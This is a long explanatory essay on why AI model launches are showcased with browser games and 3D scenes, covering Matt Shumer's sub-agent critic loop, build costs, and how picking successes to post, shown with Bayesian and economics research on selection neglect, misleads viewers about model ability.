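An even simpler visual test dates from 2024, when Willison began asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format in which code describes the shapes. *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site ifanr, traces the fashion for games to this test. Early models produced little more than two circles, a triangle and a barely recognisable bird. By 2026, models were adding feathers, a bicycle chain and scenery along the road. The article presents games as the next step, because the picture now has to respond to the user.

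### How reporters narrow the selection

On 29 October 2026, ifanr published an article in Chinese under a headline about why every new model has to make a game first. *Phantom Blade Zero*, a long-awaited Chinese action game, went on sale the same day. The article contrasts the years that such games take to make with the small games that appear online after nearly every model launch. According to ifanr, people used to expect benchmark scores from a launch and now expect a game.

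This agrees with Axios and Kobsik about what users do, and it extends the pattern beyond American models. After the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, users tested it against Claude, GPT and DeepSeek at making shooters, farming games, racing games and mazes, comparing how long each model took, what it cost and how the result looked.

ifanr also asks why AI companies increasingly like to prove a new model's strength with a game, and here the evidence is thinner. From the Opus 5.5 launch, it mentions the game comparison and leaves out the code migration and the faster web pages. It also presents the comparison as Anthropic's own, although Anthropic attributes it to a tester. From the thirteen tasks on the Astra page, it mentions only game development. Picking out the games is reasonable in an article about games, but a reader who learned of both launches this way would think that the companies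 had put games at the centre.

Kobsik uses the Opus 5 announcement in a similar way, quoting Anthropic's promise of stronger visual outputs and a testing partner's praise for the model's animations, games and 3D work. That praise is one of about two dozen customer quotations in the announcement, most of which are about programming, finance, law and other office work.

General news coverage can be more balanced. In its report on the Astra launch, Axios described a video in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The report also mentioned a circuit board and a 3D city scene. This mix is somewhat more visual than OpenAI's own list, but it wouldn't lead a reader to think Astra was built for making games. So reporters don't always favour games, but they do when the games are the news, as they often were in August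 and October.

ifanr's treatment of Google is a reminder of how much depends on labels. It notes that Google's official terms for its new system Genie 4 were "interactive worlds", "real-time simulation" and "explorable prototypes", and jokes that the result still looks a lot like a game. A count based on the company's wording and a count based on what viewers see could put the same demonstration into different groups.

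### What people do but don't post

Even a perfect sample of posts would be a poor guide to what people do with AI. Someone who uses Astra to fill in a tax form has little reason to publish the result, and doing so would reveal private information. The same is true of a company that has found an error in its accounts. People can share a snowboarding game without revealing anything private.

Some abilities can't appear in ordinary users' posts. OpenAI classed Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical", which, according to Axios, means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That may be the most consequential fact about Astra, but OpenAI says the launch version refuses to write working demonstrations of such attacks, so users could hardly have posted many of them on X.

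People who test models for a living may focus on work other than games. On launch day, Latent.Space (2026) predicted in *GPT-6 Astra* that many demonstrations would follow the "typical talk tracks". It listed computer use, playing Pokémon, the 3D design program Blender, and science and cybersecurity benchmarks. The newsletter's team had early access and instead used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. They reported that the model could choose and train other AI models, label data and repair entire software systems. This account is also selective, and it was written for readers who build software. But it shows that a heavy user can test a model extensively with little use of games.

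### Where the clustering is strongest

Judging by the count, the demonstrations companies choose to publish cluster only mildly around games and visual toys. The clustering seems much stronger once users have chosen their own prompts and posted the results. Articles about the trend then make it nearly complete, because they leave out everything that isn't a game or a 3D scene.

It is harder to say which of the users' choices matters most, because neither Axios nor Kobsik reports what the same people did with the models that week but didn't post. They may have tried mostly games, or they may have tried all sorts of things and posted the games. The articles also don't compare how widely games and other posts spread, so we can only guess at the effect of the platforms' algorithms.

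Researchers could separate some of these possibilities with a small study. They could take a random sample of all posts that share a new model's output in its first week, classify them by a fixed rule, and record how many people saw each one. If games were common in the sample, the clustering would have arisen before the posts began to spread. If games were rare but had most of the views, the audience and the algorithms would be responsible. Until then, the strongest clustering most likely arises between the user's first idea for a prompt and the decision to post, with spread and press coverage adding to it afterwards.

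## Why do browser games and 3D scenes make such good demonstrations?

Games and 3D scenes make good demonstrations because language models can write them entirely as code and viewers can judge them without any training. Claude of Duty, Matt Shumer's browser shooter from July 2026, is a good first example because so many people copied its published prompt that we have a fair idea of what the method costs and where it falls short.

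### How Shumer made Claude of Duty

Shumer asked Claude Opus 5 for a first-person shooter that would look as good as the latest Call of Duty games. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (2026) summarises the three-paragraph prompt in *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token*. Shumer sets the standard in the first paragraph. In the second, Shumer tells the model to divide the work among sub-agents, further instances of the model that each take on one part, and to keep repeating the process. In the third, Shumer adds another sub-agent as a critic to send back whatever isn't good enough. Shumer gave no program plan, file list or sequence of steps.

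Bayer, in *Loop Until a Critic Says It's Good*, quotes an English version of the prompt circulating on LinkedIn. The critic must be "really harsh" and compare the new game with the real one "side by side blind", and work should continue until every sub-agent is "utterly wowed". 鹭羽 (2026), in *Opus 5游戏提示词爆火！24小时复刻3A巨作*, quotes matching instructions in Chinese and identifies them as Shumer's Gauntlet Loop.

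The main agent splits the game into small parts and gives each one to a builder agent, which writes the code, runs it and takes screenshots. The critic compares the screenshots with the real game, points out the biggest difference and sends the part back to the builder to try again. ifanr reports that this process produced about 55,000 lines of Three.js code for Claude of Duty.

The real Call of Duty kept winning the comparisons with Shumer's game. Enterprise DNA's *"Claude of Duty" one-shot FPS demo gets a skeptical reality check* reports that Shumer's game scored between 3.6 and 5.05 out of ten and that every tester correctly identified the real game. Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI services, calls the testers "independent reviewers", which sounds like a panel of people.

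The reviewers were very probably AI agents. Shumer's prompt assigns the blind comparison to a sub-agent, and both Chinese reports describe the judge as an agent. Enterprise DNA doesn't name any reviewers or explain who recruited them. A day later, in *Matt Shumer's single-prompt Three.js FPS ("Claude of Duty")*, it described the method as one builder agent and "one ruthless critic subagent". Enterprise DNA also seems to have misunderstood the prompt. In another post, it says that Shumer specified render loops, collision logic and weapon behaviour, but the versions of the prompt that others quote contain nothing of the kind.

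If the critics were AI agents, their low scores partly reflect their instructions to be harsh, which weakens the scores as evidence for Enterprise DNA's conclusion that the game looks like a student project. The critics' identifications are better evidence, because instructions to be harsh can't help a critic work out which of two unlabelled pictures comes from the real game.

The scores also suggest that the loop never met its own target. 鹭羽 points out that Opus 5 can't really match a big-budget game yet, so the impossible standard mainly serves to keep the model working until the user stops it. Even a one-shot game made this way therefore depends on a person to decide when to stop.

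Other people who used the method did much more than that. A user called Anshu made The Long Silence, an impressive space exploration game modelled on Outer Wilds, but not in one shot. After the first playable version, Anshu gave Opus 5 another 24 hours to improve the graphics, with a critic comparing screenshots against Starfield and similar games. 鹭羽 reports that Anshu checked on progress by phone and changed the model's priorities when it spent too long on the planets. Anshu then used other Claude sessions to fix rendering faults and clean up the code.

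鹭羽 also found that the same instructions worked nearly as well with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the credit viewers gave Opus 5 may belong to the prompt.

### What such games cost

新智元 reports the cost of three comparable projects, including a scene that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made by giving Opus 5 the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* and a budget of a million tokens. The fourth row of the table describes a playable alpine valley that a user called Deedy (2026) made with Claude Fable 5 in about half an hour.

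| Project | Tokens | Reported cost | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed 3D game (新智元) | 690 million | $423 | $0.61 |
| Cycling road race (新智元) | 1.2 billion | $863 | $0.72 |
| *Lord of the Rings* scene (新智元) | 1 million (budget) | about $10 | about $10 |
| Alpine valley (Deedy) | about 500,000 | about $25 | about $50 |

The token counts in the last column vary about eightyfold, most likely because the largest ones include text that the agents reread at every step. Rereading text costs far less than writing new text, so a huge token count is a poor measure of how much work went into a demo.

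The projects have since become larger. In November 2026, Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Huit heures, c'est le temps nécessaire à l'IA d'Anthropic* (2026) covered a browser shooter that took Claude Fable 5.2 eight hours to build. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) covered a shooter built from a three-line prompt, reportedly using 8.63 billion tokens. At the rates in the first two rows of the table, those tokens would cost between $5,000 and $6,500, although Fable 5.2's prices may differ.

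### Why browser code suits language models

A language model produces text, and a browser game can be made entirely of text. Kobsik explains that in ordinary 3D development, people take objects from libraries, load textures from image files and use a game engine for the physics. In the Opus 5 demos, the model writes code that calculates the shapes, surfaces and movements when someone opens the page.

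A guard dog from a game called Raccoon Heist is a simple example. Willison (2026), in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, prints the code that Fable 5 wrote for it. The body is a sphere stretched to one and a half times its length. Smaller spheres make the head, snout and ears, and cylinders make the legs and tail. To make the dog trot, the program keeps increasing a number φ and turns two diagonally opposite legs by A sin φ and the other two by −A sin φ. The size of the swing, A, grows with the dog's speed up to a limit. The dog doesn't look realistic, but it doesn't need to in a cartoonish game.

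Models have also seen a great deal of browser code. In *VibeGame*, the open-source AI company Hugging Face describes trying several ways of making games with AI. With Unity, a popular professional game engine, results were inconsistent unless the user knew the engine well. The models did far better with Three.js and other web tools, which Hugging Face attributed to the massive amount of training data.

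That explanation is a guess, because web tools also gave the models full access to the project's files. But in *Show HN*, a developer called htdt describes a similar problem with Godot, another game engine. Models barely knew its programming language, GDScript, and kept slipping into Python, which looks similar, so the code wouldn't run. htdt fixed this partly by writing a GDScript manual for the model, which suggests that lack of knowledge was at least part of the problem.

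The size of the toolkit matters too. Phaser (2026), whose JavaScript engine many browser games use, built an agent for making games and found that it performed worse with a large set of functions. The agent started calling functions that sounded right but didn't exist. It did better with a small set that fitted into its working memory all at once, including single commands for creating a starfield or making a spaceship flash when hit.

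Games also come with conventions. ifanr points out that a model asked for a first-person game can draw on the convention that the mouse usually turns the view. A racing game needs acceleration, collisions, a clock and checkpoints, while a tower-defence game needs firing ranges, resources and waves of enemies. The user doesn't have to ask for any of this. Phaser, which has watched people request games for years, reports that they overwhelmingly name ones they know, such as Flappy Bird or Breakout. Naming a famous game lets the user specify hundreds of decisions in two or three words.

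A famous game also gives the critic something to compare with. Bayer warns that a critic with a vague brief approves everything, so an agent asked whether something looks good will say yes. It's harder to give an empty answer when asked which of two pictures looks better. Pictures of Call of Duty are easy to find for this comparison, but a company's internal stock-control program has no well-known rival with screenshots available to use.

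### One file that runs anywhere

The finished game is easy to share. A browser already handles graphics, sound and controls, so the whole game can fit into one file that anyone with the link can open. 新智元 describes a Fallout-style game, with a map to explore and characters to talk to, that takes up 2.3 megabytes.

Even a small obstacle would lose much of the audience. In *Maybe it isn't so hard to make a game engine anymore*, a developer on itch.io, a site for independent games, says the game Cave Factory had to run in the browser because most visitors leave the page if they can't play there, and few download anything. These visitors came looking for games, so people who find a link on social media are presumably even less patient.

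People can also inspect and edit a game made of code. Kobsik contrasts the Opus 5 demos with Google's Genie 3, which generates an interactive world as a stream of images and leaves the user nothing to edit afterwards. A viewer who doubts that Claude of Duty uses no outside artwork can check the code.

### Checking the work by screenshot

An agent can open its own game in a browser, take a screenshot and look for mistakes. While making Raccoon Heist, Fable 5 saw in a screenshot that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens, and fixed it. It also wrote small programs to play parts of the game. Willison quotes its final report, which describes two more faults. On real phones the picture appeared at twice its proper size, a fault that did not appear in the desktop tests. After a player won a night, an invisible layer covered the screen and blocked the button for the next one.

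Relying on screenshots limits what these demos are good at. Karpathy's scene took two hours and 5,500 lines of code, and several attempts went wrong along the way. 新智元 quotes him as saying that language models can't yet watch video natively or play a game themselves, so the model had to check its progress one still picture at a time. Lighting and textures are easy to inspect in a still picture, but it is much harder to tell from one whether a jump feels right or a level is dull.

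*Operation Blackout* (August 2026), another browser shooter made by AI agents, is an extreme case of this imbalance. Its developer built a tool that takes screenshots from cameras tied to the points where players enter the level, but never from inside a wall. A second tool makes twelve measurements of each screenshot, such as how much of it consists of flat, untextured blocks. When five scenes at once failed the test for garish colours, the developer found that the measurement was wrong and the screenshots were fine.

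This care went into the game's appearance, and the screenshots look very good. The agents finished improving the three basic graphics systems, but the developer cut the work short on eight others, which remained first drafts. A player can walk around, but the developer describes the weapons, the enemies' behaviour and the sound as "largely unverified in actual play".

### Some game, or the game you wanted

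The usual objection to these demos is that the model made some game rather than a particular game that someone wanted. *Demo porn* summarises a video in which a developer known as Prime illustrates this with an image generator. If you ask it for a crab, you'll probably be delighted with the result, because you had no opinion about what the crab should look like. But if you want a certain pose and a certain light on the shell, almost every crab the generator can draw will be wrong.

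A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a user cares about *k* features of a game but hasn't described them, and the model's choice for each one has an 80% chance of suiting the user. If the choices are independent, the chance that they all suit is 0.8 to the power of *k*, which is 100% for a user with no preferences, about 11% for a user with ten, and about 0.1% for a user with thirty. The first user will post the game and the third will give up, even though the model is equally skilled in all three cases.

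Shumer advises keeping prompts minimal and letting the agent decide the details. Prime takes this as an admission that the method can give people anything they imagine, but nothing they actually want. Prime tried to make a golf game with a stick figure. He had a first version within minutes, but the figure looked wrong and faced the ball incorrectly. After two hours of corrections, 72 million tokens and $117, he had roughly a quarter of what he had envisioned.

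Willison's prompt described a team of raccoons carrying out heists together, but in Raccoon Heist, the game Fable 5 built from it, the player's two companions just stand next to a dumpster as decoration. Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol, which built a game where the player rescues the two crewmates from a museum and stands on top of them to steal a golden sardine. If Willison had only asked for a fun raccoon game, leaving out the teamwork would not have been a mistake.

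When an AI copies an existing game, testers can count its errors by comparing the copy with the original. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) examined AI-made text versions of two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The copy of Slay the Spire was playable, and the tester beat the final boss using some cheats. The tester could also list faults that would have passed for design decisions in a new card game: many events and some potions were missing, some special items did nothing, and the player could choose opening bonuses that aren't in the real game.

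Some people do get the game they wanted, so Prime's objection is too strong if it means that nobody does. In *Shepherd's Dog*, the programmer van Gilst (2026) describes a years-old idea for a game, used to try out each new model. In June 2026, a newly released Anthropic model built the game in one go, producing a single file of 2,319 lines in 45 minutes for a little over €20. Van Gilst found it fun and "exactly how I imagined it". This account is more convincing than most success stories because the idea came before the result and van Gilst also published the earlier models' failed attempts.

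Size probably explains much of the difference, since a small game about a sheepdog leaves fewer details to disagree about than a big one. In *I made a Mario Galaxy game with Claude Code and Three.js*, the developer supertommy (2026) knew exactly which game to imitate and still needed 53 days and 76,000 lines of code, with Claude Code doing 95% of the work. Prime says that a single good level for a multiplayer shooter takes hundreds or thousands of hours of adjustment, and no shooter made in a day has had that much.

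People may now find it harder to use existing games as targets. At the end of October 2026, Parker (2026) reported in *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games* that Anthropic had told Claude not to recreate any specific existing game, even under a new name. Kicevski (2026) found the rule in the instructions for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and described it in *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to avoid a fight with game publishers, but it also pushes users towards looser requests, whose results are harder to judge as wrong.

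### Anyone can judge the result

Most people can tell within seconds whether a game looks good and responds to the controls. Kobsik notes that judging these demos takes no programming skill. ifanr gives a similar reason for the popularity of Willison's pelican-on-a-bicycle test. The test is crude, but anyone can see without explanation whether the bird is sitting on the saddle.

The US tax form that OpenAI listed among GPT-6 Astra's tasks makes a weaker demonstration. To check a tax return, a viewer would have to know the tax rules and see the taxpayer's private records. Checking would also take a while, and a correct return is not very exciting. A protein analysis works even less well as a demonstration, because a picture of a folded protein can look just as convincing when the structure is wrong, and it may take an expert or a laboratory to find the error.

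Mistakes in a game also do less harm than mistakes in professional work. If a raccoon in a game gets stuck in a wall, people laugh and the demo may even spread further. If a company shows its model filling in a tax form incorrectly, customers may copy the mistake and owe the government money. The company therefore has to check demos of professional work much more carefully, and its lawyers will probably want to review them first.

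Quick judgements are also shallow. In a few seconds, viewers can judge mostly how a game or scene looks, and they need longer to notice that a game is boring.

### Why these demos spread

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012) found that readers were more likely to email *New York Times* articles that stirred them up, whether with awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. A clip of a 3D world generated from one sentence can easily inspire awe. It may also make a game artist angry or anxious, and either feeling could lead them to share it too.

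This evidence is only indirect because Berger and Milkman studied newspaper articles, not game demos. They also found that readers liked to share useful articles, so a demonstration of how to do your taxes should have some chance of spreading, even if it inspires little awe.

AI companies had seen in 2025 that a visual craze can bring them many new users. That March, people used ChatGPT's new image generator to turn family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that new users were arriving far faster than after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Later that year, people used Google's image model Nano Banana to make pictures of themselves as plastic figurines, and Google's Gemini app gained many users.

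The timing makes it likely that the crazes caused much of this growth, but games may not have the same effect. Anyone with a photograph could make a Ghibli picture in a minute, often for free. Most people who see a game that cost $423 to make will at most play it for a while, not make their own. Cheaper games, such as Tree Appreciator, which Willison made in an ordinary chat window, are closer to the 2025 crazes.

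### Who gains from them

The companies that sell the models benefit most obviously. OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes only one game among thirteen tasks, but the first twelve entries in *Showcase projects*, OpenAI's gallery for software developers, are all games or interactive scenes. They include a marble run, a walk through Paris, a fight between plush toys, a dungeon crawler and a game about delivering coffee on a tiny planet. Even the most scientific of them, a cross-section of a living cell, is a 3D scene to explore. Developers might build such things with OpenAI's models and pay for the tokens.

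AI companies benefit even more from users' demos, because the users pay for them. Agents told to continue in a loop until they are "utterly wowed" can use a lot of tokens before somebody stops them. The sums are tiny next to a large AI company's revenue, but customers rarely pay hundreds of dollars to make an advertisement for a product they already use.

People with early access to a model can publish before everyone else, when interest is highest. A good demo may also get them quoted in the launch announcement, as happened to the tester who praised Opus 5's animations and games. This gives them some reason to look for tasks that make the model look good, even if nobody asks them to.

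The reward for independent creators is attention. Enterprise DNA counted 977 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) for Claude of Duty on the code-sharing site GitHub after two days and 1,547 a day later, when 253 people had also copied the code. Shumer, who runs an AI company and invests in others, had more to gain from the game than a hobbyist would. He writes on his website that he uses his audience to "shift startup trajectories". In February 2026 he had published an essay arguing that the public badly underestimates AI. It got more than 80 million views, and 鹭羽 remarks that the wave of games supplied him with examples.

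Sites such as X and GitHub gain visitors whether the comments are admiring or furious. Sceptics can profit too. Enterprise DNA ends its post about the disappointing scores with an offer to build something more reliable for the reader's business.

These incentives would favour games even if we could learn nothing about a model from them. We can't tell from the incentives alone whether people choose games for the publicity or because they find them informative, and most people who post them probably have both reasons.

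### Is a game a hard test?

ifanr makes a good case that games are informative. Even the simplest shooter has to keep track of the player's position, the direction of the camera, every enemy and every bullet, and update them all many times a second. When the player fires, the program works out the bullet's path, checks whether it meets an enemy, reduces that enemy's health, plays an animation and changes the score.

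Making a working game is a harder test than making a login page that only has to look right, because each part of a game can work on its own while the game as a whole does not. If the camera turns and the character doesn't, the player slides sideways. If a bullet passes through an enemy without registering a hit, the gun is useless. If the enemies, the score and the levels don't share the same information, the player can shoot everyone and never reach the next level. A web page with a broken button can still look perfect in a screenshot, but a player often notices that a game is broken the first time they press a key.

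This defence works only if viewers play the game themselves. Many people see only a clip on social media, where the person who posted it chose the route through the level and could cut out the moment when the gun stopped working.

Visitors who try a game only briefly will also miss many of its faults. The blocked button in *Raccoon Heist* appeared only after the player had won a night, so a visitor who played for twenty seconds would never have found it. In *Operation Blackout*, most visitors will first try walking around, which works.

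A game can work properly and still be bad. When Willison played the finished Raccoon Heist, the controls, guards and music were fine, but the game was very easy, and a player who had collected everything could only wait for dawn. Willison called it an impressive starting point but "not a good game". By October, when Claude made Tree Appreciator, models had become better at making games good, which you can't check just by pressing a key.

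Games hardly test whether a program gets the right answer when nobody would see a mistake. If a rifle in Claude of Duty does 10% more damage than intended, no player will notice, and the game may even be more fun. A payroll program can also start up without errors and respond to every click while paying everyone 10% too much.

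## What can a viewer infer from a success that was picked to be shown?

Suppose someone posts a browser game and says that a new AI model made it from one prompt. A viewer plays it for ten minutes and it works. How far the viewer can expect the same from their own prompt depends on how many attempts there were and how the poster chose this one.

### How many tries were there?

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that attempts are independent, so a failure makes the next attempt neither more nor less likely to work. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case, somebody has a success to post:

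P(at least one success in *n* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of producing at least one success to show in 50 tries, because the chance that it fails all 50 times is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even 14 tries give it slightly better than even odds.

Suppose a viewer knows that the model is either weak, with *p* = 5%, or strong, with *p* = 50%, and considers the two equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the viewer multiplies the odds that the model is strong by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is from a strong model than from a weak one. If the poster announced a single attempt beforehand and it succeeded, the ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. The odds go from even to 10 to 1, and the probability that the model is strong rises to about 91%.

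If the poster instead made 50 attempts and showed one that worked, a strong model was almost certain to produce at least one working game, and a weak model had a 92% chance of doing so. The ratio of those chances is only 1.08, which leaves the probability that the model is strong at about 52%. The viewer has learned almost nothing about the model, even though the game on the screen may be the same.

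| Tries behind the post | Chance that a weak model has a success to show | Chance that a strong model has one | Probability that the model is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 81% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 52% |

A picked success can still be fairly good evidence of what an AI can do, for example if the poster chose the game from five attempts.

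The table is for a viewer who knows how many attempts there were but not how many succeeded. A viewer who knows both can infer much more. If exactly one of 50 attempts worked, the odds are trillions to one that the model is the weak one. Even a casual remark that the first two attempts failed and the third worked helps, because it puts the probability of a strong model at 73%. If the first success came on the fifth attempt, the probability is only 43%. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5.5 sped up web pages in 39 of 40 tries is therefore much stronger evidence than one dramatically faster page. A few scientific showcases include a similar count.

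Usually the viewer knows neither number. Suppose they think it equally likely that the poster announced one attempt or picked a success from 50. The correct answer is then 61%, lower than the roughly 72% they would get by averaging 91% and 52%. A success is more likely to turn up in 50 tries than in one, so seeing a success lowers the chance that this was the only attempt from 50% to 22%.

A truthful caption can still mislead. If 1,000 people each try the weak model once, about 50 will succeed, and all 50 can truthfully post that it worked the first time. Most of the other 950 will post nothing. For someone who sees one of those 50 posts, the relevant number of tries is much closer to 1,000 than to one. An attempt counts as a fair single try only if the viewer would have heard about it whether it succeeded or failed.

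The viewer's own attempt meets that condition. Starting from 52%, one success raises the probability that the model is strong to 92%, and one failure lowers it to 36%. Either result is more informative than a success that a stranger picked from 50 attempts.

Real attempts aren't quite independent. Some prompts are beyond the model's ability and will fail however often somebody sends them, so 50 tries at the same prompt give a weak model less than a 92% chance of at least one success. People who reword the prompt after each failure have a chance closer to what the formula gives, and may even exceed it because they learn what works.

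### Picking the best one

Someone who gets ten working games will usually post their favourite, which exaggerates the model's ability in another way. Suppose players rate all of a model's games and the scores follow a bell curve. How far the best of several games scores above average depends on the number of games and on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, the best of three is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.2, which is higher than roughly 99 in 100 of the model's games.

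Picking the best result to show can also skew comparisons between models. If a user has a favourite model make a game three times and an equally good rival make it once, each of the four games is equally likely to be the best, so the favourite's best game beats the rival's only game 75% of the time.

Picking the best result also favors erratic models. If one model's games average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a steadier model's games average 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5, most users would be better off with the steadier model. But its best game out of 50 will score about 7, while the erratic model's best will score a little over 8 and make a more impressive post.

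Each extra try helps less, though. The best of 1,000 games is only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, one standard deviation more than the best of 50. This makes comparing highlights over time more informative. People were already posting their favourite AI-made games and scenes a year before the wave of August 2026. If the best new ones are far better than the best old ones, a larger number of users can't easily explain it, and the models have very probably improved.

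### Picking a task that suits the model

Suppose a model is reliable at one of twenty kinds of task and fails at the rest. A demonstrator who knows which kind that is can announce a single attempt, film the whole thing and succeed, without hiding any failures. A model that could do all twenty kinds would have produced the same film, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the film can't help a viewer tell the two models apart. If the kind of task had been chosen at random, the general model would have been 20 times as likely to succeed as the narrow one.

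Most demonstrators are somewhere between these extremes. For Willison, Three.js was a safe choice, but a fun game about trees was not. When a poster has chosen a task where the model was likely to look good, a viewer who wants a game can make some allowance for that choice, but a viewer who wants a payroll program has a bigger problem.

The choice of task misleads viewers less if someone made it before the model existed. Van Gilst, a programmer who tests each new model on a years-old idea for a sheepdog game, couldn't have picked that idea to suit the model that finally succeeded. Van Gilst could still choose when to write about it, but that choice is fairly harmless because the failures of earlier models were also published.

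### Should silence count as bad news?

People who post demonstrations could say how many attempts they made, and a well-known argument in economics implies that it is in their interest to do so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Grossman's paper was about warranties and product quality.

Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10. Each seller can prove their product's quality at no cost or keep quiet, but can't lie. If everyone keeps quiet, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the sellers with quality 6 to 10 gain by proving theirs. Buyers then know that the remaining products average 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs too. The average of the last three is 2, so the seller with 3 proves it, and then so does the seller with 2, whose product buyers would otherwise rate at 1.5. Only the seller with quality 1 has no reason to prove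 it, so buyers can safely assume that a seller who keeps quiet has the worst product. Economists call this process unravelling.

If this worked for AI demonstrations, a poster whose model had succeeded nine times out of ten would say so. A poster with seven successes would also give the count, so that viewers wouldn't assume it was lower, and posters with fewer successes would do the same for the same reason. Posts without a count would then almost always come from people whose models had rarely succeeded.

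Several of the assumptions fail. First, a poster can't prove that there were no other attempts. Even a full transcript, like Willison's for Tree Appreciator, can't rule out attempts in other chats. A live attempt announced in advance comes closer to proof, but few people make one.

In the theory, sellers also know the quality of their own products. Someone who sent one prompt and liked the result has no success rate to report, so they aren't hiding anything. But viewers can't easily tell them apart from people who know the rate and choose not to report it. Measuring the rate can also be expensive. One of the 3D games from August 2026 cost $423 to make, so 50 runs would cost more than $21,000.

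Hobbyists also have different motives from the sellers in the theory, who lose money when buyers assume the worst. Someone who posts a funny raccoon game loses very little if readers think it took thirty tries. Much of the selection also happens without a seller, as when 950 people get a dull game and close the tab without trying to hide anything from a buyer.

AI companies fit the theory much better. They test their models before release, can afford repeated runs and want customers to think well of the product. A viewer therefore has more reason to be suspicious when a company's launch video gives no success rate than when a hobbyist's post gives none. The company may still have left the number out to avoid making the video boring.

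### Do people allow for what they can't see?

Unravelling also requires an audience that notices silence and draws the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped early.

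On average, the senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, and the less scepticism they expected, the more they withheld. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists write for a wider audience, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

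Investors make the same kind of mistake about advertisements. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and the 100th percentile for performance. Companies can achieve such a high rank without skill by choosing which funds to advertise. If a company had just three funds, all of which picked their investments at random, and advertised whichever had done best, the median rank of its advertised fund would be the 79th percentile.

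Koehler and Mercer then ran two experiments. In the first, novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In the second, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected this mistake when the advertised funds came from a large, well-known company, although people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer infer that people understand selection well enough but don't think of the cases they haven't seen. If that applies to AI demos, a caption as short as "best of 50" might help a lot.

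Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, looked more closely at why people neglect missing evidence. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. The 74 people in the main group knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

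In one round, a participant who began with 150 and guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was (520 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers with two 70s in place of the missing ones, and their mean answer was 109.8. The main group's mean answer was 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the numbers on the screen.

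Although the overall result was halfway, very few participants consistently made a partial correction. Slightly more than half followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Ignoring them also lowered expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 in the main group and €10.32 in the control group.

Enke found that a short on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, so the arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty. Neglect also fell when the visible numbers were easier to average, even though correcting for the missing ones was no easier. Enke's explanation is that people busy with what is in front of them never think about what is missing. A viewer exploring a lively 3D world may be even busier, but nobody has tested that.

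Some of Enke's participants completed six rounds and learned the right answer after each pair, but did no better afterwards. This is slightly at odds with Jin and colleagues' finding that people were not sceptical enough specifically when they lacked repeated feedback. The two games differ in many ways, so it isn't clear how much feedback people need. Viewers of AI demos get feedback only if they try the model themselves, and if it disappoints them, they may blame their own prompt.

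Experts' results can be especially misleading to other people. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes. They found strong evidence of selection neglect, which was more severe when the other players were more sophisticated. Presumably skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, so their results look better than those of a typical project. Something similar may happen with AI, since people who have spent months learning which prompts work will post results that a beginner can't easily match.

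### From one task to another

A viewer who allows for all this and correctly concludes that a model makes good games nine times out of ten still has to decide what that implies about other work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks people are bad at this. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes performance, doing a particular task well, from competence, the broader ability that a person who did the task well would normally have.

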